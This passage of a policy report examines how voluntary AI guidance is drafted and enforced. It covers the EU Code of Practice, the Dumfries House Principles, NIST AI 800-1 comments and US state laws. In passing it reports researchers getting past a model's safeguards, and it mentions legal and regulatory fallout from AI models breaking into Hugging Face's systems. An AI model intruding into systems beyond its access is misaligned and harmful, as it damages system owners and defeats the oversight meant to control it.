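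Google had complained of the opposite, objecting in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Both complaints have some basis. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. The reported list of invitations to the provider workshops included 15 US companies, nearly half the total, which implies that just over 30 companies were invited, or about 8% of all the organisations. Providers were a small minority, but they could talk directly to the chairs in meetings that the rest couldn't attend.

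Most other participants had much less contact. In the working groups, they submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They couldn't unmute themselves or comment during meetings. Participants had a better chance of getting a question considered if they coordinated their votes, but they had no full list of who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

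Resources also differed widely among participants. Civil society organisations often had one or two people to follow the whole process, and deadlines were short. Participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. Campaigners had long asked for their own workshop, but didn't get one until after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

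The evidence of unequal access is strong, and the Commission has acknowledged the separate provider workshops, but there is weaker evidence that this access changed the text. In Corporate Europe Observatory's best example, Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. That looks like successful lobbying, but the chairs may have had other reasons for the change. Minutes of the provider workshops might help settle why it was made, but sources told the investigators that other participants never received them, despite a commitment to share them.

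Corporate Europe Observatory also wrote before the chairs had finished, so its findings are about drafts. But complaints about access continued in June 2025, when *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the final stage.

The companies' main source of power was their ability to refuse to sign, which equal speaking time wouldn't have removed. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies stayed out, so the drafters had to offer them enough to get them to join.

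Campaigners could also threaten to leave, but the threat gave them less power because the Code didn't depend on their signatures. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others worried that staying would make a weak text look legitimate but that leaving would weaken it further.

The companies' power had limits. Meta refused to sign the final Code, which suggests that the chairs hadn't given it everything it wanted.

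### The Dumfries House Principles

A much smaller group took 11 weeks to produce the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for developing and using AI. On 17 September 2026, King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House, his charity's headquarters in Scotland. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) reports about 30 invitations. *The king and AI* (ABC News, 2026) lists Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, among the guests.

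The King asked them to consider what principles should guide AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs private discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks with participants. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes about two months of negotiation. Ditchley published the principles on 4 December.

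| | PAI Guidance | EU Code | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening meeting to publication | About 6 months | Just over 9 months | 11 weeks |
| Participants | More than 40 institutions | About 1,000 people | About 30 people invited to the first meeting |
| Who led the writing | Partnership on AI staff | 13 independent experts | Ditchley Foundation |
| How providers took part | As members of the working group | In the working groups and separate workshops | In confidential talks |
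| Who could comment on a draft | Anyone | Registered participants and observers | People in the talks |

The comparison is slightly too favorable to the Dumfries House process. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) puts the document at five pages, and ten principles are much quicker to agree on than detailed commitments. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) explains that the aim was to set out values and limits for judging choices, not to design a system of regulation.

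Small elite meetings have advantages. A chief executive can agree to wording on the spot, while a policy employee may need to consult several departments. People may also concede more in private because nobody will report that they backed down.

They still have to agree on wording. Before the September meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the industry might need to slow down and proposed that companies and countries coordinate. Huang opposed this and told the meeting that each company should hold back its own products when they weren't safe enough. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that one of the ten principles is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. Amodei could read that as support for a coordinated slowdown, while Huang could read it as a description of what good companies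 already do.

Some of the document is less vague. Faisal reports that the principles require a human to make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or freedom. This rule is clearer than most of the PAI baselines. It may have been easier to accept because it mainly restricts armies, courts and hospitals, whereas a minimum testing period would have restricted the companies in the talks.

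Outsiders know less about how this text came about than about the other two. The King said there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but the talks were confidential, so readers can't tell what the disagreement was about or who conceded. Ditchley's announcement lists six companies whose staff contributed, but describes most of the other participants only as leading voices from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy, so readers can't count the company and civil society drafters as they can for the PAI working group. It also isn't clear who formally agreed to the result, because LaCasse calls the companies signatories, while Faisal reports that the document has no list of signatories.

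### Who wasn't in the room

None of these processes gave a major role to the people most affected by the decisions. Partnership on AI's board consulted labour experts in July 2023, but no union representative or data worker belonged to the working group. A single consultation is a poor substitute for membership, because an expert who tells the board in July that job applicants need a way to complain won't be there in September to notice if somebody has moved the idea from the baseline to the recommended practices.

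It's hard to say how much the choice of participants changed the PAI Guidance. Data workers did not take part in the drafting, yet guideline 17, which covers them, has one of the document's firmest baselines. Partnership on AI had worked on their pay and conditions before 2023, so it had standards ready to use. The guidance does less for people affected by other companies' products, because its baseline for feedback leaves them out.

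People who might be harmed would need more than an invitation to take part. A company pays its policy staff to attend meetings, but a data worker who earns 10 cents an image loses income every hour she spends in one. Organisers could pay participants who aren't paid by an employer to attend, offer interpreters and share drafts early. They could also give unions or community groups several seats, so that one person doesn't have to speak for everyone who might be harmed.

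### In defence of letting companies help

Companies know things that outsiders don't, such as how long an evaluation takes, what their logs contain and which safeguards users get around first. Drafters without that knowledge could easily ask for something impossible, for example that a provider limit how often people use a model they have already downloaded.

This is a good reason to question companies closely, but drafters can do that without letting companies choose the wording. The EU's provider workshops were one way to do it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that one could see the arrangement as a compromise. The Commission included civil society, which the AI Act didn't require, and also gave providers direct access. The compromise would have been fairer if everyone had received the minutes.

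Supporters can also argue that companies are more likely to adopt guidance they helped to write, because an employee who spent a summer on the text can explain it to her colleagues and push for its adoption. This is plausible, but adoption could also be high because the companies steered the guidance towards what they already did. If a company already gives outside testers two weeks, persuades the group to recommend two weeks, and then announces that it complies, nothing has changed for the testers. Adoption counts in favour of the process only when companies do something they weren't doing before.

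Independent drafting most directly addresses worries about company influence, but that independence depends on more than the chairs. The AI Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and a research body, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to support the work. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Wavestone was helping French companies adopt a Microsoft AI product, that Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several large model providers, and that Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of CEPS.

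Insiders said the contractors mainly organised meetings and handled communications, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. That could matter, because a summary of hundreds of comments leaves most of them out. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the two campaign groups had taken the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

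A member of the European Parliament later complained to the Ombudsman that the Code seems to exempt providers, in some circumstances, from keeping energy information that the AI Act requires. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026). According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission had replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. This limit helps protect the chairs' independence, but it also means that officials can't correct a mistake in a single line themselves.

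## What does public comment change?

Public comment is a fixed period in which anyone may criticise a published draft. It can reach people outside the drafting group, such as developers of open-source software. In the PAI Guidance and a US guide on misuse, drafters responded to comments mostly by covering more organisations, changing wording and adding explanation. They rarely asked more of developers, and the US drafters dropped one firm demand after critics asked them to explain it better.

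### Partnership on AI's guidance

Partnership on AI took public comments on the guidance from 24 October 2023 to 15 January 2024. It promised to release an updated version in 2024 and to set up a group that would study how the guidance is used, through yearly case examples or analysis.

The workshop with GitHub followed on 11 April 2024. According to Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*, 50 experts discussed how to make open models safer without making them less accessible, and how to divide the work among organisations. The paper on the value chain came out in July, and three checklists followed in November.

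In the frontier checklist, Partnership on AI credits the comment period with showing that it needed to look beyond model providers. But it had already listed shared responsibility across the value chain as a next step in October 2023, before anyone had commented. Open models were also spreading quickly, making up 65.7% of the 149 foundation models released in 2023, up from 33.3% in 2021. The comments probably gave the work a higher priority, but some of it would likely have happened anyway.

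The guidelines themselves barely changed:

| | October 2023 document | November 2024 frontier checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline titles | 22 | The same 22 |
| One-sentence summaries | 22 | 21 the same; the one on decommissioning now mentions only frontier models |
| "Foundation model" | A model with general functions, for use in many contexts | A large base model that people can adapt, including for use in agents |
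| "Model provider" | Trains models that others may build on | Also distributes them, for research, as open source or commercially |
| Other organisations | Listed by role | Introduction refers to separate guidance for adapters, hosts and application developers |

The practices under each guideline may have changed more. The 2023 document has only titles and summaries, with the rest on a website. The checklist doesn't mark any changes, so a reader would need a saved copy of the old website to find them.

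Commenters can't tell why a suggestion wasn't adopted, which is frustrating. Suppose an evaluator wrote in December 2023 that guideline 7 should say how many weeks outside testers get. The checklist says only that they get "sufficient" time, so she couldn't tell whether Partnership on AI had rejected her suggestion, failed to reach agreement on it or overlooked it. Partnership on AI's November 2024 article on lessons for the EU describes one theme from the comments, but doesn't say how many people commented or which suggestions the organization rejected. Neither the article nor the frontier checklist includes a case example.

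### The seven objectives of NIST AI 800-1

The effects of comments on NIST AI 800-1 are easier to trace, because both drafts and many of the comments are public. The document covers "dual-use" foundation models, those that are good, or could easily be made good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. The second draft kept seven objectives but reworded all of them. The last column applies them to the company whose next model may be good at finding software flaws.

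| First draft | Second draft | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk | List likely attackers and what the model would do for them |
| Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk | Choose safeguards and budget for them |
| Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | Limit which staff can reach the weights |
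| Measure misuse risk | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments | Test the model's hacking ability and have a red team attack the safeguards |
| Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Release the model only with safeguards that match the risk |
| Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse | Look for attacks and block the accounts behind them |
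| Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices | Publish its methods and results |

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft of NIST's guidelines on misuse risk. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes that followed. NIST added an appendix on evaluation methods and two long appendices, one on cyber misuse and one on chemical and biological misuse. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, made the advice more useful to developers of open models, and added a section on other organisations in the supply chain.

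### Why "model theft" became "unauthorized access"

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected to the phrase "model theft". A developer that gives its weights away has little reason to worry about someone stealing them. Mozilla suggested "Unauthorized Model Replication" or "Malicious Model Adaptation", and wanted a definition based on breaking the model's licence or terms of service.

NIST dropped the phrase "model theft", as Mozilla wanted, but adopted neither of the proposed replacements. It also didn't adopt the definition Mozilla wanted. NIST defines unauthorised access as a break-in by someone with no right to enter the system, and puts violations of the terms of service under a separate heading, "unauthorized use".

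Adding "if necessary" to the objective's title also changed less than it seems to. NIST's first draft had already limited the objective to cases where preventing theft was necessary to manage misuse, so the new title makes that limit easier to notice but adds no exemption.

Mozilla's comments on marginal risk had more effect, or at least more support. Mozilla wanted NIST to judge a model by the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology and information. NIST had already advised developers in the first draft to compare their model with other tools that an attacker could use. In the second draft, it added the idea to the document's scope, which now covers "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces".

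Suppose a new open model writes phishing emails about as well as ten models that people can already download. Under the first draft, its developer would consider those ten models when estimating the harm, whereas under the second the developer could argue that phishing is outside the document's scope. The change spares small developers some pointless work, but it also makes the choice of comparison models much more important.

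### Why bias stayed out of scope

In the first draft, NIST excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's confident false statements). The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the research institute Data & Society objected in a joint comment. CDT and Data & Society made two main arguments:

- People can misuse a model in order to discriminate. Researchers had got past one model's safeguards and made it respond to a request for a video game that rewards violence against minorities.
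- The harms that NIST did cover fall unequally. Sexual images made without consent mostly target women and LGBTQ+ people, while automated filters often remove a disproportionate share of images of LGBTQ+ people. A safeguard could therefore work badly for some of the people it should protect.

NIST didn't widen the scope in the second draft. The scope section no longer names bias, discrimination or hallucination, and says more generally that the document doesn't address all important risks. In the joint comment, the Center for Democracy & Technology had called the exclusion of such risks a significant failure, but in March 2025 it accepted that one document couldn't practically cover everything.

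That seems a reasonable concession on the first argument, since a full treatment of discrimination would need its own document. The second argument is harder to dismiss, and NIST could have addressed it without changing the scope by asking developers to check whether their safeguards against intimate images work equally well for different groups.

### How the risk threshold disappeared

In the first draft, NIST asked each developer to identify a level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable. The developer would set a threshold for each kind of attacker and attack, weigh the risks against the benefits, and record the thresholds.

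CDT and Data & Society wanted developers to record their reasoning as well. They pointed out that several AI companies claimed to weigh risks against benefits before release but gave little detail about how. They also thought a developer couldn't sensibly set its risk tolerance before it knew what the model could do and how well the safeguards worked.

In the second draft, NIST replaced this practice with one that matches each expected capability to suitable safeguards. Developers record how they chose the safeguards and why these are adequate, which keeps some of the explanation critics had asked for. They "consider" their tolerance for risk, but NIST no longer asks them to set the threshold that the critics wanted explained.

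Under the first draft, the company in the example might write before training that the risk is unacceptable if an amateur can use the model to break into a hospital's network. If a red team of amateurs later does so, the risk is clearly unacceptable by the company's own standard. Under the second draft, the company might write that it will add filters and check users' identities if the model can produce working attacks. If the amateurs still break in, the company has to argue about whether its safeguards are adequate, without having said in advance what would count as inadequate.

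### A gain and a loss on red teams

One request from CDT and Data & Society matches a change almost exactly. They noticed that NIST called methods for evaluating safeguards immature but overlooked that the safeguards themselves were immature. The second draft's list of challenges includes the sentence "Safeguards are often underdeveloped and brittle".

Commenters had less success on red teams. NIST originally told developers to rely on outside experts who were meaningfully independent. CDT and Data & Society called this recommendation important, but only in a footnote. Their main text asked for people with relevant expertise and a wider range of backgrounds. In the second draft, developers choose a red team by its ability to do the task, considering expertise, independence, diversity of perspectives and conflicting incentives. This includes the expertise and diversity the two groups asked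 for, but makes independence one factor among several.

The Center for Democracy & Technology then had to ask for independent experts again in its second comment. Commenters write most about what is missing from a draft. It may be worth defending the good parts just as firmly, because someone else could be asking to remove them.

### Who can take credit for a change?

Similar wording is weak evidence that a particular comment caused a change. With more than 70 experts commenting, several groups probably asked for the same thing. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomes several changes that matched its earlier feedback. The AI Alliance reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for Democracy & Technology was also pleased to see several of its themes in the new draft. All three could be right, and NIST's staff could also have had some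 of the same ideas on their own.

Partial changes are even harder to interpret. In its response to the first draft, IAPS recommended restructuring the objectives to follow a model's lifecycle. NIST kept the seven objectives but added a diagram showing the stages at which each one mainly applies. The diagram could be a compromise with IAPS or an unrelated improvement.

The trade association SIIA wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" if developers had no technical guidance for carrying them out. NIST instead changed its definition of an objective from an "aspirational outcome" to a "target outcome". But it added that current approaches are "still nascent" and that developers may be unable to achieve some objectives fully. SIIA might reasonably count this addition as a win, even though NIST didn't adopt the label.

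The second comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and its outcome is unclear. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes AI 800-1 as still active in August 2025, which is weak evidence about its status a year later. NIST has continued to work on narrower subjects. In November 2026, it asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

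NIST may therefore not yet have answered the Center for Democracy & Technology's other second-round requests. The center wanted NIST to explain the purpose of each document that developers produce, so that developers write documents their readers can use. It also wanted developers to protect users' privacy when looking for misuse, and cited Anthropic's Clio as a sign that they can.

### Two changes to the EU Code

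The EU Code went through three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 before the final version in July. Only registered participants and observers could comment, so the consultation was narrower than the other two.

The Code's treatment of discrimination weakened and then partly recovered. The first draft included large-scale discrimination on the main list of systemic risks. The third draft made assessing it optional, as Google and Microsoft had asked. In the final Code, discrimination is still not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, but signatories have to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks from their model. A provider whose model is often used to screen CVs therefore has to consider discrimination, but it can still conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

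The third draft asked signatories that used web data collected by others to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the collectors had obeyed websites' instructions not to crawl them. The final copyright chapter covers crawling by signatories or on their behalf, but drops the check on data they obtain from others. This is convenient for providers, but it may also reflect a real difficulty, since a company that obtains an old dataset may have no way to learn how it was collected.

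The final Code doesn't explain either change, so readers can't tell why the chairs made them.

### What comments can and can't show

Public comment is a good way to find out whether a draft is clear. If Mozilla's staff can't tell how "model theft" applies to a model that anyone may download, other developers will probably have the same trouble, so one comment from a confused expert is enough to show that a passage needs work.

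Public comments can also show that a practice isn't feasible. Mozilla pointed out that the original developer can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. Drafters can check a claim like this without trusting the person who makes it. They need more caution when a company says that a test would take too long or cost too much, because the company has an interest in the answer and may be the only one with the figures.

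Outsiders can also easily spot organisations that the guidance leaves out. Partnership on AI and NIST both gave more attention to hosting services and organisations that adapt models after public comment. Comments give some idea of whether companies will accept a practice, although a company may publicly oppose a practice it would adopt if its competitors had to do the same.

Support in public comments doesn't show that a practice reduces harm. Suppose a draft asks hosting services to remove, within 48 hours, models designed for making intimate images, and 60 out of 70 comments support it. The drafters have learned that the rule is popular and probably clear. But if the services remove 1,000 models and users upload 950 of them elsewhere within a week, the rule has achieved very little, even though the services followed it. To discover this, someone would have to count the models or the victims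 before and after the rule took effect.

Comments can draw attention to evidence about harm. CDT and Data & Society cited research in which even harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards. That is a good reason for developers to warn the companies that adapt their models. But the support for this advice comes from the experiments, so it would be no stronger if more organisations had cited them.

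The case examples that Partnership on AI promised could help show whether the guidelines are feasible. For instance, an account of a provider trying to apply guideline 22 could show whether the provider managed to set a threshold for labour market risks and what resources that took. Even a good example would provide little evidence about harm unless someone also measured what happened to the workers.

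### Who comments and who doesn't

The organisations that commented on AI 800-1 employ people to write such comments. They include a browser maker, a trade association, civil liberties groups and policy institutes. Specialists in security and public health wrote second-round comments such as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

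Writing a public comment takes considerable work. Mozilla's is 15 pages long, and the joint comment from CDT and Data & Society is 16 pages with 43 footnotes. A woman whose colleague has made a fake sexual image of her is unlikely to write anything similar, or even to hear that NIST is asking for comments. CDT and Data & Society raised the interests of people like her and urged developers to consult those targeted by misuse. That is much better than nothing, but the two groups had to choose which of these people's concerns to include.

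Many commenters also have something to gain. Mozilla disclosed that it offers its own tool for running open models and was investing $35 million in technology startups, some of them working on AI. Its interest in lighter demands on open-source developers is a reason to check how heavy the burden on small developers would be, but it doesn't make Mozilla's point about local models less true.

Counting comments is a poor way to measure support for a rule. If 40 of 70 commenters want a weaker rule, this may only mean that it affects organisations with policy departments, which are more likely to comment. Drafters who want to hear from other people have to approach them, for example by paying a victims' group to review the pages on intimate images or by interviewing data workers in their own language.

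### A simple test of a comment process

A good process lets outsiders read the comments, learn why the drafters accepted or rejected the main ones, and see what changed.

| | PAI Guidance | NIST AI 800-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | None in the November 2024 article or frontier checklist | Many commenters published their own; NIST warned that it might have to release any of them under freedom of information law |
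| Reasons | Credits comments for one theme, the wider value chain | Lists the main changes, with brief reasons |
| Changes | Readers must compare the texts themselves | Readers must compare the texts themselves |

NIST does better, mainly because it published two complete drafts and a list of updates. But the list leaves out what may be NIST's most important retreat, the removal of the risk threshold. Someone who read only the list would think that NIST had just expanded and clarified the document.

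A short table of replies to comments would fix most of this. One row might read: "Several commenters said that 'model theft' does not suit open models. We accept this in part and now refer to unauthorised access, but we treat breaches of a licence separately because they need different safeguards." The reason in this example is invented, but the drafters could give a real one in a sentence or two. US agencies have to answer significant comments when they make most binding rules, though not when they write voluntary guidance like this.

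NIST took about six months to produce its second draft, which would have been enough time to sort and answer every suggestion. If 70 commenters made 20 suggestions each, one person spending ten minutes on each of the 1,400 suggestions would finish in about six weeks, or sooner if many were similar. Some comments contain security details that nobody should publish, but drafters can remove those and still explain what they decided.

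## When does voluntary guidance become an obligation?

Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the PAI Guidance, but a practice that starts as advice can become binding in several ways, some of which don't require a new law.

### How advice comes to bind

Suppose a company follows guideline 7 and announces that outside experts will test each of its models for six weeks before release. It then releases a model after only two weeks of testing. Whether anyone can enforce the promise depends on who relied on it and which laws apply.

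Legislators can refer to guidance in a law. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets model providers use a code of practice to show that they comply. If a company signed a code that included six weeks of testing but stopped after two, the regulator could ask why.

Following guidance can help a company defend itself when a regulator accuses it of breaking the law. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's AI risk framework or a similar one. Following the framework is voluntary, but a company that ignores it may lose this defence.

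A public promise can become enforceable because customers or investors believed it. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against the photo app Everalbum, which had kept the photos of users who closed their accounts after saying it would delete them. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had trained on users' pictures. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. A developer that advertised six weeks of testing to customers or shareholders could face similar claims, although someone would have to show that the promise mattered to those customers or shareholders.

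Buyers can make guidance binding by putting it in a contract. US defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information must follow NIST's security publication SP 800-171, because the Defense Department's contracts require it. A bank could likewise require six weeks of outside testing from a model provider, and cancel the contract if the provider stopped the testing after two.

Finally, a court could use guidance to decide whether a company took reasonable care. No court appears to have judged a foundation model developer this way yet, and the closest precedents come from other industries. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs at the time had none. Under the same reasoning, a developer couldn't defend itself just by showing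 that its rivals also tested for two weeks, and published guidance could help a plaintiff show that a better precaution was available.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The claim relies on California's law against computer intrusion, so the court may decide it without considering what careful developers do.

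### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU is the clearest case of a law that refers to guidance. The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- document the model, and give information to regulators and to companies that build on it
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used in training

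Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission of them, evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but providers have these duties whether or not they sign. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance* (2025) lists a lighter burden and greater legal clarity as the benefits of signing. A provider that refuses has to design its own method of complying and persuade the AI Office that it is adequate. The Commission has warned that such providers may get more requests for information. It can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

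Most of the large providers signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it. According to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, Meta's Joel Kaplan complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". If he is right about the scope, Meta may be able to comply with less work than a signatory, but it risks the AI Office disagreeing.

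The Code is also becoming harder to distinguish from a law in practice. The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 used methods that lawyers apply to statutes, such as examining the ordinary meaning of the words and the purpose of the provision. A company that signed the Code as a flexible promise may now need legal advice to interpret it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, as planned, but the EU delayed other parts of the AI Act. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force six days earlier, moved the main rules for high-risk systems such as CV screeners to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the changes. The delay gives a recruitment firm's supplier more than a year of extra time but doesn't apply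 to the provider of the underlying model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The amendments also gave the AI Office more work by making it solely responsible for AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. But Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. If 40 models counted as posing systemic risk, the unit would have less than one person per model.

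The AI Office calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions fail (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It can then demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, impose a fine, or have the model withdrawn.

The AI Office took the first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to model providers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, argues that the requests show the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters another way. The regulator thus now measures companies that never signed the Code against it, even though it is voluntary.

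These requests are still far from a fine, and critics think the AI Office has been too passive. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the AI Act for the European Parliament, that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These could help it learn of the next incident sooner, although a 36-person unit would still have to investigate.

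### State laws in the US

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but three states have passed laws on frontier models.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and must not make materially misleading statements about whether they are following it. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

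New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the governor presented as something Congress should have done (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law adds an annual independent audit of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). This goes well beyond the PAI Guidance, but auditors still lack an agreed standard.

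### Attempts to override the states

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal attempt since then, arguing that no president or agency has this power (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Congress can override state AI laws, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to do so for three years.

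Trahan's FRONTIER Act would replace state laws on frontier safety with heavier federal duties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and pass an annual audit. The largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, including its use inside the company.

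The penalties differ enormously. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover breaks one duty for 90 days, and a court counts this as a single violation:

| Law | Maximum fine | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $1 million per violation per day | $90 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $300 million |

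A $1 million fine is 0.01% of this developer's turnover, so SB 53 probably works more through publicity and the wish to avoid a lawsuit than through the fine.

The FRONTIER Act is only a bill. In late September, Duball said Congress was at an impasse. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the November midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

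### The "morally binding" commitment

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to have "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and to set up a board committee to review the findings. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the controls should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

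Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had already promised to do it.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed on some with a White House task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

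Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year but little else, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. A company could hire one on 30 December, agree on a narrow audit, and still meet the commitment.

If a company breaks the pledge, the most likely legal consequence is a claim that it deceived its customers or investors. The FTC would be the obvious federal agency to bring a consumer case, but Duball points out that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. State attorneys general could bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, but they would have to show that a promise made at the White House misled buyers.

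In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the commitment as a largely positive path to self-regulation that leaves some questions unanswered. By contrast, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

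The public can read the Joint Commitment. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June, was still unpublished three months later, when advocacy groups asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Outsiders can't hold a company to the framework without seeing it.

### The Paris Declaration

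On 9 November, nine countries and nine companies signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the diplomatic counterpart to the American Joint Commitment. The countries include France, the UK, Japan and Canada, but not the US or China. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents. Microsoft signed only the declaration, while Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed only the Joint Commitment.

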